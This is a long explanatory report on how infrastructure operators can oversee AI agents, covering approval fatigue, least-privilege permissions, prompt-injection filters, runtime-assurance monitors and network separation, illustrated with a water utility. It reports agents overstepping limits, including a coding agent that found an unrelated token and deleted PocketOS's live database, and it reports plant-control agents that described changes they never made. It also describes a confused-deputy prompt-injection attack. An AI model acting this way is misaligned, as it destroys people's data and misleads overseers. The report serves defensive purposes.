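Steve Tidwell, a threat-management director in the aerospace and defence industry, argues in Security Management's *The Authority Gap* that people "cannot effectively audit machine-speed reasoning" and so rubber-stamp it. His example is a reviewer who has to find a 0.05 mm deviation in a 10,000-line log. He wants people to oversee agents' rules and limits rather than individual transactions.

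Tidwell offers no data, but he is clearly right about processes that finish before anyone can read a request. In both experiments, however, people approved actions they should have questioned even though the software waited for their answer. Reviewers could also approve actions they should question if a slow agent sends too many similar requests. Tidwell does keep human approval of every recommendation as an early stage in an agent's deployment.

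The supervisor could review plans instead of steps. Reviewing one daily schedule might take half an hour, far less than 16.7 hours. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, although users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

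Reviewing a plan helps only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. A pump schedule is easier to enforce than a coding plan written in ordinary language, because software can compare every command with the approved setting and reject any that differ. Plan review is therefore probably the best form of approval for the water utility.

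Another approach is to base the threshold for human review on an action's consequences. *The Singapore Consensus* reports Microsoft's view that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. This reduces the workload, but Yan's results suggest that reviewers may still approve many of the actions that are rightly sent to them.

Automated checks can replace some human review. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's checking model blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their inattentive review to the automated check would have raised the total only to 89.6%.

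The automated check did worse in an earlier test on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it gave similar advice again in August. Care matters because the results from the 1,053 testers show that hurried approvals give little protection.

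Operators can also require human approval for any action that staff cannot reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible and 73% had some human involvement. If those proportions held elsewhere, staff could review every irreversible action without being overwhelmed. But Anthropic used its own model to make the estimates, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. Physical effects can take longer to reverse. Staff can stop a pump in seconds, but a tank that has lost 10 percentage points and refills at 4 points an hour will take two and a half hours to recover.

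The same research offers some support for supervision. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to active monitoring. That is plausible, but the figures do not show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much.

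Drills may be the most useful response because they test whether review works at the operator's own site. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors for reviewers to find, and giving a break or more training to those who miss them. They also suggest rotating staff between tasks and tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. If the utility planted a faulty schedule, other software would have to stop it from reaching the pumps.

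Occasional tests are a slow way to measure how many faults supervisors miss. If the utility plants one faulty schedule a month and the supervisors catch all 12 in a year, they could still be missing as many as 22% of such faults, by the same 95% calculation used for trials. A training session with 50 saved schedules would give a faster answer, though staff will be more alert when they know it is a test.

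Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results. Supervisors who lose pay for missing planted errors may reject good schedules to protect themselves, and bonuses for electricity savings give them a reason to approve bad ones. The utility should keep missed errors and electricity savings out of supervisors' performance targets and give supervisors enough time to reject a schedule.

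## Identity, permissions and tool access

Reviewers miss many of the harmful actions they are supposed to catch, so operators also need to limit what an agent can do. An agent with no access to the billing system cannot delete customers' records, even if a supervisor mistakenly approves the deletion. The methods come from ordinary IT security and include authentication (checking who is making a request) and authorisation (deciding whether they may make it).

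### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the shift supervisor at the water utility has approved tomorrow's pump schedule, and the scheduling agent now has to send it to the SCADA system. The language model proposes a tool call, which is text containing a tool's name and the pump settings. The pumps don't change until the surrounding software acts on that text. In *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating a language model as an untrusted source of code, so the software should validate the text first. It can check that the tool is on an approved list and that every pump speed is a number from 0 to 100. Without this check, the software could apply a garbled setting or run an unvetted tool.

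The software that runs the agent then proves the agent's identity, typically by signing the request with a private cryptographic key. ASD's ACSC recommends giving each agent its own keys or certificates and refusing any agent missing from a central register. If the SCADA system doesn't check the agent's identity, any program that can reach it over the network can send a schedule. The key should stay out of the language model's input, because a prompt injection could cause the model to reveal it.

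Next, a separate program, which security engineers call a policy decision point, compares the request with the utility's rules. It might check that this agent may write schedules, that the schedule covers only the stations the agent manages, and that the settings match the version the supervisor approved. The rules are ordinary code, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. Without a check outside the model, only the model's compliance with its instructions prevents a harmful call.

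If the request passes, the utility's software issues a temporary credential, or token, that can be used only to send one schedule to one system within the next five minutes. The common alternative is a permanent key. NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026), a blog post based partly on public comments, explains that such keys give broad access to a service to anyone who obtains them. People often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the utility replaces its keys once a year and one leaks on a random day, a thief has about six months on average to use it. A leaked five-minute token will usually expire before anyone finds it. Some newer tokens also require the sender to prove it has a matching private key, so a copied token is useless by itself.

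The tool checks the token, writes the schedule and returns a result. If the tool accepts requests without checking the token, an intruder or the agent itself can call it directly and bypass all the earlier steps. The agent should also treat the result as untrusted, since a compromised tool can send instructions back to the model.

The tool and the policy software log the agent's identity, the supervisor's approval, the rule that allowed the call, the command and the result. The agent should have no write access to these logs, because a manipulated agent could delete them and the utility might never learn which request caused a problem.

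These checks need little computing, since checking each of 2,000 daily pump actions separately would mean one check every 43 seconds on average. The bigger drawback is that the agent cannot act if the policy software fails. This is tolerable for the pump scheduler because the stations fall back on their fixed rules, but a control loop that cycles every few milliseconds could not wait for an answer from another computer.

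### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone manipulates into using its authority on their behalf. The May 2026 joint guidance illustrates the problem with a hypothetical organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to vendors. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its output.

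An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert sounds, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

Checking the agent's identity would not have helped, because the requests to the payment system did come from the purchasing agent. ASD's ACSC does not say which of its recommended controls would have stopped this attack. The table lists the most likely candidates, and its descriptions of what each would do are inferences.

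| Step in the attack | Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker compromises a minor tool | Approved list of tools and versions, with regular checks | May detect a replaced tool, but could miss a flaw in an approved one |
| The tool gains the agent's access | Separate credentials for the tool, limited to its own function | Stops the attacker from using the agent's credentials directly |
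| Requests through the tool manipulate the agent | A check of the original requester's rights on every call | Blocks anything the requester could not do directly |
| The agent changes a contract | Read-only access to signed contracts | Prevents the change, whoever asks for it |
| The agent approves a payment | Human approval, then a credential for that payment only | Blocks the payment unless the reviewer misses the problem |
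| The logs look normal | A record of the requester and the tool as well as the agent | Speeds up detection but does not prevent the loss |

The payment system's rules should also limit running totals. A limit of $5,000 per payment would not stop 100 payments of $4,900, which add up to $490,000. A daily limit of $20,000 would stop the fifth payment in a day.

A useful general rule is that an agent should be able to do only what appears in all three of these sets of permissions:

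allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions ∩ what the task needs

Suppose a water utility's maintenance agent can read tickets, open work orders and change alarm limits. A contractor, who may only file tickets, asks it to lower the alarm limit at station 14. The agent has permission to change the limit but the contractor doesn't, so the policy software blocks the request.

Checking the requester's permissions does not prevent the change if the contractor hides the same instruction in a ticket and the shift supervisor asks the agent to summarise the day's tickets, because the supervisor is allowed to change alarm limits. Only limiting the agent to the permissions its task requires prevents the change, since it needs just read access to summarise tickets.

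According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), NIST likewise believes that stopping a confused deputy takes four controls together: delegation, which links the agent's authority to the person it acts for; least privilege; separation of the access policy from the agent; and access decisions that always follow fixed rules.

### Why permissions need checking at every call

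A permission that is correct when an agent starts can become wrong while the agent is running. Suppose the pump scheduler starts with access to all 200 stations, and two hours later its owner withdraws access to station 14 because a crew is repairing a pump there. If the software checked permissions only at start-up, the scheduler could keep sending commands to that pump until someone restarted the software. The crew should have physically disconnected the power, but access control should not depend on their having done so.

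Attackers can exploit the same gap, as in the joint guidance's customer-support example, so ASD's ACSC recommends checking identity and authorisation centrally for each request. Short-lived tokens only partly solve this. If a five-minute token were issued at 09:58 and the owner withdrew access at 10:00, the token would still work until 10:03 unless the tool checked with the policy software again before acting.

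### Why agents need separate accounts

Suppose the utility saves time by giving its pump scheduler, maintenance agent and billing agent one shared account. The account needs enough access for all three jobs, so a prompt injection in a maintenance ticket could reach pumps and customers' bank details. The logs would show the shared account but not which agent used it. Disabling the account to stop the maintenance agent would also stop the other two.

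NIST says that people commonly share their passwords with agents or use their own accounts to run agents on a local computer. The agent can then do everything the person can, and other systems cannot tell the two apart. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files and programs they can reach.

Agents can create a security risk by asking staff for credentials during a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, lets an agent ask its user for more information. This helps when an instruction is unclear, but an agent could also use it to request a password. The protocol includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way.

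### Why filters cannot replace limits on access

Operators can scan incoming text for instructions aimed at the agent and remove anything suspicious. ASD's ACSC recommends such filters but says input controls only partly reduce the risks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude from earlier research that cleaning the text and marking which parts are instructions "help but are not yet reliable". They advise operators to assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

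An attacker can usually try more than once. If a filter catches 99% of injections and an attacker submits 100 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This assumes the attempts are independent. The actual chance could be lower, because a good filter might block similar messages for the same reason, or higher, because an attacker could learn from the failures.

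Access limits still apply after the filter fails. If the maintenance agent can only draft work orders, an injection in a ticket can produce a false draft but cannot change a pump setting. The false draft could still waste a crew's day. An agent that can read confidential files and send email could also leak those files without exceeding its permissions, so the utility should avoid giving both abilities to an agent that reads messages from strangers. Filters are still useful because they reduce the number of bad requests that reach the other controls.

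Even tight permissions may not contain an agent if it can reach other credentials. NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials or exploit vulnerabilities to gain more access, and something similar happened at a small software company in April 2026.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent deleted the company's live customer database in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

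The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. The token, which PocketOS had created to manage web domain names, gave access to everything in PocketOS's Railway account. The agent sent one command, and Railway deleted the live data without asking for confirmation.

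The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct missing records from payments, calendars and emails.

Crane says the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When he asked the agent to explain the deletion, it said it had guessed that only the staging environment would be affected. This is plausible, but a language model can give a convincing explanation of its actions that is wrong, so the command and the token are better evidence of what went wrong.

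Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that the company's system had treated the agent's request like one from any authorised program. Crane says PocketOS could not have used a narrower token because every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

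The token needed a limit on the types of action it allowed as well as on where it applied. Abdelwahab describes tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, and mentions detailed permissions only for outside applications that log in on a user's behalf. If PocketOS needed to manage domain names for its live system, a token limited to that system might still have allowed the agent to delete that system's data.

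Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but it immediately erased those deleted through its API. The agent used the API, so the safeguard did not apply. Railway (2026) has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The change would have made this deletion easy to reverse, though it does not stop an agent whose token has broad permissions from taking a service offline.

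### The AWS outage

A December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, also involved broad permissions. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system used by customers, according to The Decoder's summary of the report. Kiro reportedly chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. This was separate from the 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

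Amazon disputes the report and says the cause was user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. It says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. According to Amazon, the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that by default Kiro requests authorisation before acting, but that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. It is unclear from these accounts whether someone approved the damaging action or had turned off the authorisation prompts.

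Amazon's explanation is compatible with much of the newspaper's account. Permissions determine how much damage an agent can do, but the agent still has to choose the damaging action. An engineer with the same permissions might have looked for a less drastic fix. Under either account, the practical response for an operator is to narrow the agent's permissions, which it can do much more reliably than it can predict what the agent will choose.

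Amazon says it added numerous safeguards but names only one, mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. A reviewer could catch a role with overly broad permissions before an agent uses it, but would need to see exactly what the role permits.

Another reported rule change is less certain. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, after problems with Amazon's shopping site. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement. It said only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that AWS was not involved.

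The PocketOS and AWS incidents show how broad permissions can turn an agent's mistake into an outage, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens. Neither company was an OT operator, and neither incident involved physical equipment. A water utility could copy Railway's 48-hour delay for deleting records, but that delay would not reverse a physical action such as draining a tank.

### Operators' access controls and the pressure to grant too much

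Infrastructure operators have published very little about the permissions they give to agents. Lovejoy observes that their identity policies assume human decision-makers, which suggests that many operators have yet to adapt these policies to agents. Some development teams in other industries give agents read-only access, a simple and effective limit for agents that only need to investigate or report.

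A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 65% of enterprises had experienced at least one agent-related incident, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. The figure covers enterprises in general, and IT Brew does not report how many of the incidents involved excessive permissions.

The reasons for granting too much access are easier to find. NIST says that organisations are under pressure to show a return on their AI spending, and that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial working. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders set a target of 80% weekly use of Kiro. Such a target gives engineers little reason to spend extra time narrowing permissions, although it does not require broad ones.

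Suppose an agent needs 12 permissions and the engineer who sets it up identifies only 9. The agent fails three times, and each time the engineer has to ask the security team for another permission and wait two days. A broad administrator role would take five minutes to set up and work the first time. The engineer bears all the extra work and delay of being careful, while any harm from the broad role may not appear until the engineer has moved to another job.

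Asking a person to approve each new permission reduces the agent's standing access but adds to approval fatigue. NIST compares this fatigue to attacks in which criminals send repeated login prompts until the victim accepts one.

Operators can narrow an agent's access more easily if they first run a parallel trial to see which permissions it uses. If a utility gave a test copy of an agent 40 permissions and it used 9 in three months, the utility could start by removing the other 31. The agent might need some of those only in a storm or after a burst main, so the utility should also test rare situations in a simulator and have a quick way to grant temporary access. It should also search for old tokens before the agent starts work. In the PocketOS case, deleting the unused token or keeping it off the developer's computer would have prevented the agent from using it.

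### NIST's work on agent identity

Operators may eventually get more detailed instructions from NIST. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper on using existing identity standards for agents. The paper asks organisations how they identify agents, protect their keys, delegate authority and keep tamper-proof records. It also asks how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, which is the hardest part of the engineer's job in the example above.

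The paper considers several standards that cover different parts of a tool call:

| Need | Standard | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting an agent to tools | Model Context Protocol | A common way to find and use tools and data |
| Identifying a program | SPIFFE | Cryptographic identities for running software |
| Identifying a user or an agent acting for one | OpenID Connect | Tokens that carry identity and consent information |
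| Granting access | OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Tokens that authorise access to a service |
| Applying detailed rules | Next Generation Access Control | Policies that link users, resources and their attributes |
| Managing accounts | SCIM | A way to create, update and remove identities across systems |

Adopting a standard does not guarantee narrow access. An operator can use OAuth to issue a token that permits almost everything, and NIST acknowledges that modern systems still often grant access too broadly.

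The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference talk summary, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published the following month, sets out ten principles.

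Biometric Update reports that, under the ten principles, each agent should have its own identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle, so an operator that asks a supplier to comply with all ten may find that no product does.

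According to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and is accepting further feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) NCCoE plans to build demonstrations with commercial products and publish a practice guide.

The guide will probably be most useful for agents on a utility's business network. The concept paper lists office work, cyber security and software development as possible uses, and its initial scope excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. The paper has no case in which an agent sends commands to OT. Many older pump controllers could not check a short-lived token, so a utility would have to put newer equipment in front of them to check each command.

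## Limits enforced outside the agent: safety systems and network separation

An authenticated agent with permission to set pump speeds can still choose a speed that floods a reservoir. Access controls do not prevent this, because the command is authorized. Engineers therefore try to design the surrounding equipment to keep the process safe whatever the agent does, as they already do for mistakes by staff and ordinary automation.

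### Why safety should not depend on the agent

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a tight turn in an F-16 fighter, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system detected that a crash was imminent, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It could do this without any information about why the pilot was flying badly.

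In this arrangement, known generally as runtime assurance, a simple mechanism checks the commands of a more capable controller, either a person or a computer, and overrides any that would be unsafe. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) notes that on aircraft these systems can supervise complex flight software as well as pilots.

The mechanism only has to keep the process within its limits, so it is easier to verify than an agent that must also save electricity. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes, which would help operators whose suppliers keep updating the agent's model. A simple mechanism also helps with failures too rare for trials to rule out. Commercial aviation, for example, aims for catastrophic failures rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers cannot test an agent to that standard, but they can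 analyse a short program that compares a water level with a set limit.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise recommends enforcing limits during operation, because testing beforehand cannot cover every situation a learned system will face. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should be used to add to an operator's confidence in the main controller, not to justify deploying one that nobody trusts.

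The table shows how the water utility could protect a reservoir with a safe limit of 5.0 m. All the figures are invented.

| Layer | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on commands | Software rejects pump speeds above 80% and changes that are too large or too frequent | On every command |
| Monitor | Hands the pumps to the station's existing fixed rules, which stop the inflow gradually | At 4.85 m |
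| Independent safety system | A separate float switch cuts power to the pumps | At 4.97 m |
| Physical protection | An overflow pipe carries water to a drainage channel | At 5.0 m |

### Bounds on each command

The simplest limit is an operating envelope, which sets a minimum and maximum value for each setting. Operators also need to limit how fast the setting changes. Limiting the size of each step is not enough, because an agent allowed to change a pump's speed by 5 percentage points at a time could raise it from 20% to 80% in 12 minutes by sending one command a minute. A minimum wait between commands and a limit on the total change per hour would prevent this.

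In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested such limits at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, on a real plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Language-model agents changed the plant's settings in 14 live runs, and every command went through the same fixed code. The code checked whether the agent could change that setting in that run, whether the new value was in range, and whether a person had recently intervened. It then checked the size of the step, the hourly and cumulative change, and the time since the last command. If the command passed every check, the code wrote the value, read it back and logged it.

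This layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen were for settings outside the agent's authority in that run, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. The agents still brought the humidity or temperature measure into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs.

The 25 refusals are evidence that an agent will try to use any control that seems relevant, even if its operator meant it to use only one. They do not mean that the layer prevented 25 accidents. The researchers had told the agents the goal but not which setting they could change, so some wrong guesses were inevitable. Eleven of the requests were for the chilled-water setting, which the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply-air temperature.

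The agents' accounts of their actions were unreliable. In at least four runs, they reported changes they had not made. One agent sent no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back from the plant. Operators should therefore rely on the safety layer's log to find out what an agent did.

*APEXA* (2026) describes similar protection at a synchrotron, a research machine that produces intense X-rays. The language model's commands to the motors must first pass five fixed checks, including limits on how far, how fast and how long a motor may move. In tests with four language models, the paper reports a result of 0/200 for motor safety, which presumably means that no unsafe command got through. Fixed code gives the same answer to the same command, so repeating those 200 tests would add little. It remains uncertain whether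 the five checks cover every dangerous movement.

Tight bounds also make an agent less useful. In Joo and Kim's temperature test, the permitted range would have let the agent warm the chamber by about 1°C. The cumulative limit reduced this to about 0.5°C, short of the 0.6°C goal, although any rise above 0.3°C counted as success.

Software can also test a command before applying it. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), every change the language model proposes must first run safely in a simulation. This check can reject settings that are each in range but unsafe together, though it depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

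### When a monitor should take over

A permitted pump speed can still overfill a reservoir if customers use less water than expected, so operators also need to monitor the water level. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable but unproven controller, a simple proven controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. At the water utility, the agent would be the unproven controller and the station's existing fixed rules the proven one.

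The monitor must act while the proven controller can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but braking can no longer save it. For a rising water level, the condition mirrors the one for a supervisor's low-level alarm:

takeover level = limit − fastest rise × (detection time + response time)

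Suppose the reservoir's limit is 5.0 m and the level can rise by 1 cm a minute. The monitor checks it every 5 minutes, and the fixed rules need 10 minutes to stop the inflow. In the worst case, the water passes the takeover level just after a check. It rises 5 cm before the next one and up to 10 cm more before the inflow stops. The monitor must therefore take over at:

5.0 − 0.01 × (5 + 10) = 4.85 m

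If the sensor can read 3 cm too low, the takeover level should fall to 4.82 m. Checking every minute would raise it to 4.89 m and give the agent slightly more room to operate.

The utility should calculate the fastest possible rise from the equipment's capacity, because past records may not include the worst case. If the reservoir has a surface of 2,000 m² and the pumps can deliver 20 m³ a minute, the level rises by 1 cm a minute when nobody is drawing water. If the utility then adds a pump that raises the inflow to 30 m³ a minute, the level can rise by 1.5 cm a minute, and a monitor still set to 4.85 m could let the water reach 5.075 m. The correct takeover level is now 4.775 m, even though the agent and the monitor are unchanged. The utility should therefore recalculate the takeover level whenever it changes the pumps.

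The monitor also needs a lower level for returning control to the agent, perhaps 4.6 m. If it used 4.85 m both to take control away and to return it, the pumps could keep switching between the agent and the fixed rules.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built this design for two small machines. In one, a neural network balanced a pendulum while a monitor checked every 2 milliseconds whether a simple controller could still recover it. When someone pushed the pendulum, the monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pendulum before the neural network resumed control.

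The second machine was a rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. Separate software measured distances with a laser sensor, lowered the speed limit near obstacles and stopped the rover if it came too close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the software limited the speed near the walls and the rover finished the course.

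These were demonstrations, and the researchers do not report a failure rate over many runs. They chose smaller safety margins at the rover's sides because larger ones would have caused too many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide. Utilities could face the same pressure to reduce margins. If staff are used to filling a reservoir to 4.9 m, they may see a monitor that takes over at 4.85 m as a nuisance and ask for a higher setting.

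A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible and lets the agent continue, instead of handing over control completely. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, note that filters can introduce chattering, meaning rapid switching or correction. At a pumping station, this could wear out the equipment. The drawback of a Simplex monitor is that it must restrict the agent to conditions from which engineers have shown that the proven controller can recover, and a cautious analysis may make that range quite small. Jäger and colleagues report that their Simplex design for mobile robots stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

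*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a filter by adding increasing random noise to a controller's commands. Without a filter, safety violations became more severe as noise increased. With the proposed filter, no violations were observed in any tested condition. Random noise is a limited substitute for an agent's mistakes because a confused agent may repeatedly err in the same direction.

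### Safety systems with their own sensors

The monitor may depend on the same level sensor and network as the agent. A safety instrumented system avoids this by having its own sensor, controller and way of shutting the equipment down. The agent should not be able to change the safety system's settings.

At the reservoir, this could be a float switch that cuts power to the pumps within one minute. The switch detects the level continuously, so the takeover formula gives 4.99 m. Setting it to 4.97 m leaves 2 cm for its own error. Cutting the power suddenly can send a damaging pressure surge through the pipes, so the monitor starts with a gradual stop. In the worst case, the switch would act before the gradual stop finished, and the utility would have to accept the surge to prevent a flood.

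Physical protection needs no software. An overflow pipe works because water runs downhill, and a relief valve on a pressurised pipe opens when the pressure overcomes a spring. Prompt injection cannot change either, but both can block or corrode, and their capacity is limited. If water enters the reservoir at 20 m³ a minute and the overflow pipe carries away only 15 m³, the level keeps rising by 0.25 cm a minute. With walls 30 cm above the pipe, staff would have two hours to stop the pumps before water spilled over the top.

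An AI agent can affect these protections indirectly, for example by making the plant run closer to its limits than staff did. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to expand their existing safety procedures to cover the AI system's possible failures and ways to bypass or replace it. They also recommend deciding which thresholds will trigger the fallback to conventional control.

### Functional-safety standards for AI

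Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main international document on AI in this field. It covers using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls, and using AI to design safety functions. Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) adopted the report unchanged.

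The float switch is a conventional safety function around AI-controlled pumps. This is probably the easiest of the three uses to justify, because engineers can assess the switch by established methods without showing that the agent is reliable. If an AI system decided when to cut the power instead, the utility would need evidence about the AI itself.

A technical report offers information and guidance, so an operator cannot use it as a set of requirements for certification. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, may be more useful for that purpose. ISO/IEC registered a project for the first part, titled "Requirements", in May 2024. BSI, the UK's national standards body, says that the scope is unchanged from the original document and that the new one includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. The third part, which contains examples, was at the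 committee-draft stage when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. An operator that buys a system before the series is complete may therefore have to reassess the system later.

### Keeping the agent off the control network

Network separation prevents an agent, or an intruder who controls it, from reaching the equipment directly. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer "push-based" arrangements, in which the OT network sends data out and the AI system has no lasting connection back in. The water utility could copy its tank levels to a server on the business network every five minutes. An attacker who controlled an agent there could steal the copies or give staff bad advice, but could not use that link to start a pump.

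A data diode physically restricts a network link to one direction, typically with a transmitter on the OT side and only a receiver on the other. Software can impose the same restriction, but an intruder may be able to change its settings.

A one-way link suits an agent that gives advice, but the pump scheduler has to send a schedule back. The guidance also recommends brokered connections, in which an intermediary handles the exchange. The agent could leave its schedule on a server between the two networks, so it would never open a connection to the control network. At a set time, software on the OT side would collect the file, check it and pass it to the SCADA system.

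| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| One-way export | Read copies of OT data and advise staff | Staff follow bad advice, or someone steals the data |
| Brokered exchange | Leave a file for OT software to collect | A correctly formatted file contains a harmful schedule |
| Direct connection | Send commands to OT at any time | An intruder uses the agent's connection |

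The broker cannot check whether a schedule is sensible, so the utility still needs bounds and a monitor on the OT side. If the bounds were on the business network with the agent, one intruder could disable both.

The guidance's map of AI uses and its advice on data flows together give a rough rule for each network layer. Language models on the business networks (levels 4 and 5) should work on exported data. Predictive models at levels 0 to 3 may run inside the OT network, where separation from the business network does not limit what they can do. For these models, operators have to rely more on safe operating bounds, tests of whether the AI responds in time, and a fallback to conventional control.

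Suppliers can undo this separation. CISA and ASD's ACSC say some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. They advise operators to ask whether a product can run on site or without continuous access to the supplier's cloud, and to route any new remote connection through the checkpoints they already use.

Separation also does little to stop an intruder who is already inside the control network. The zero trust approach to security addresses this by checking every request, wherever it comes from. But in OT, a failed check might block an urgent command. If the utility puts newer equipment in front of its older controllers to check the agent's commands, the float switch should still be able to cut the power without passing that check.

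### Where fixed limits fail

A monitor does nothing if its sensor reads 4.2 m while the water is at 4.95 m, and the agent may keep pumping because it receives the same false reading. Sensor faults also cause unnecessary shutdowns. At Joo and Kim's plant, a humidity reading stuck at 0% once triggered a chain of equipment stops.

Comparing different measurements can reveal some of these faults. If 20 m³ of water enters the reservoir each minute and 8 m³ leaves, the level should rise by 0.6 cm a minute, or 9 cm in 15 minutes. If the level reading has not changed by then, at least one sensor is wrong and the monitor should take over. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses.

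Actions that are each within limits can also cause harm together. If 40 stations start a 90 kW pump at once, they draw 3.6 MW, which could overload a shared power supply rated at 3 MW. A limit on total power would prevent this, but someone has to anticipate the need for it.

Slow drift is harder to catch. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model proposed purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. A gate copied the simulated plant's current state, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets and checked nine limits. If a proposal failed, the gate used the last target it had accepted.

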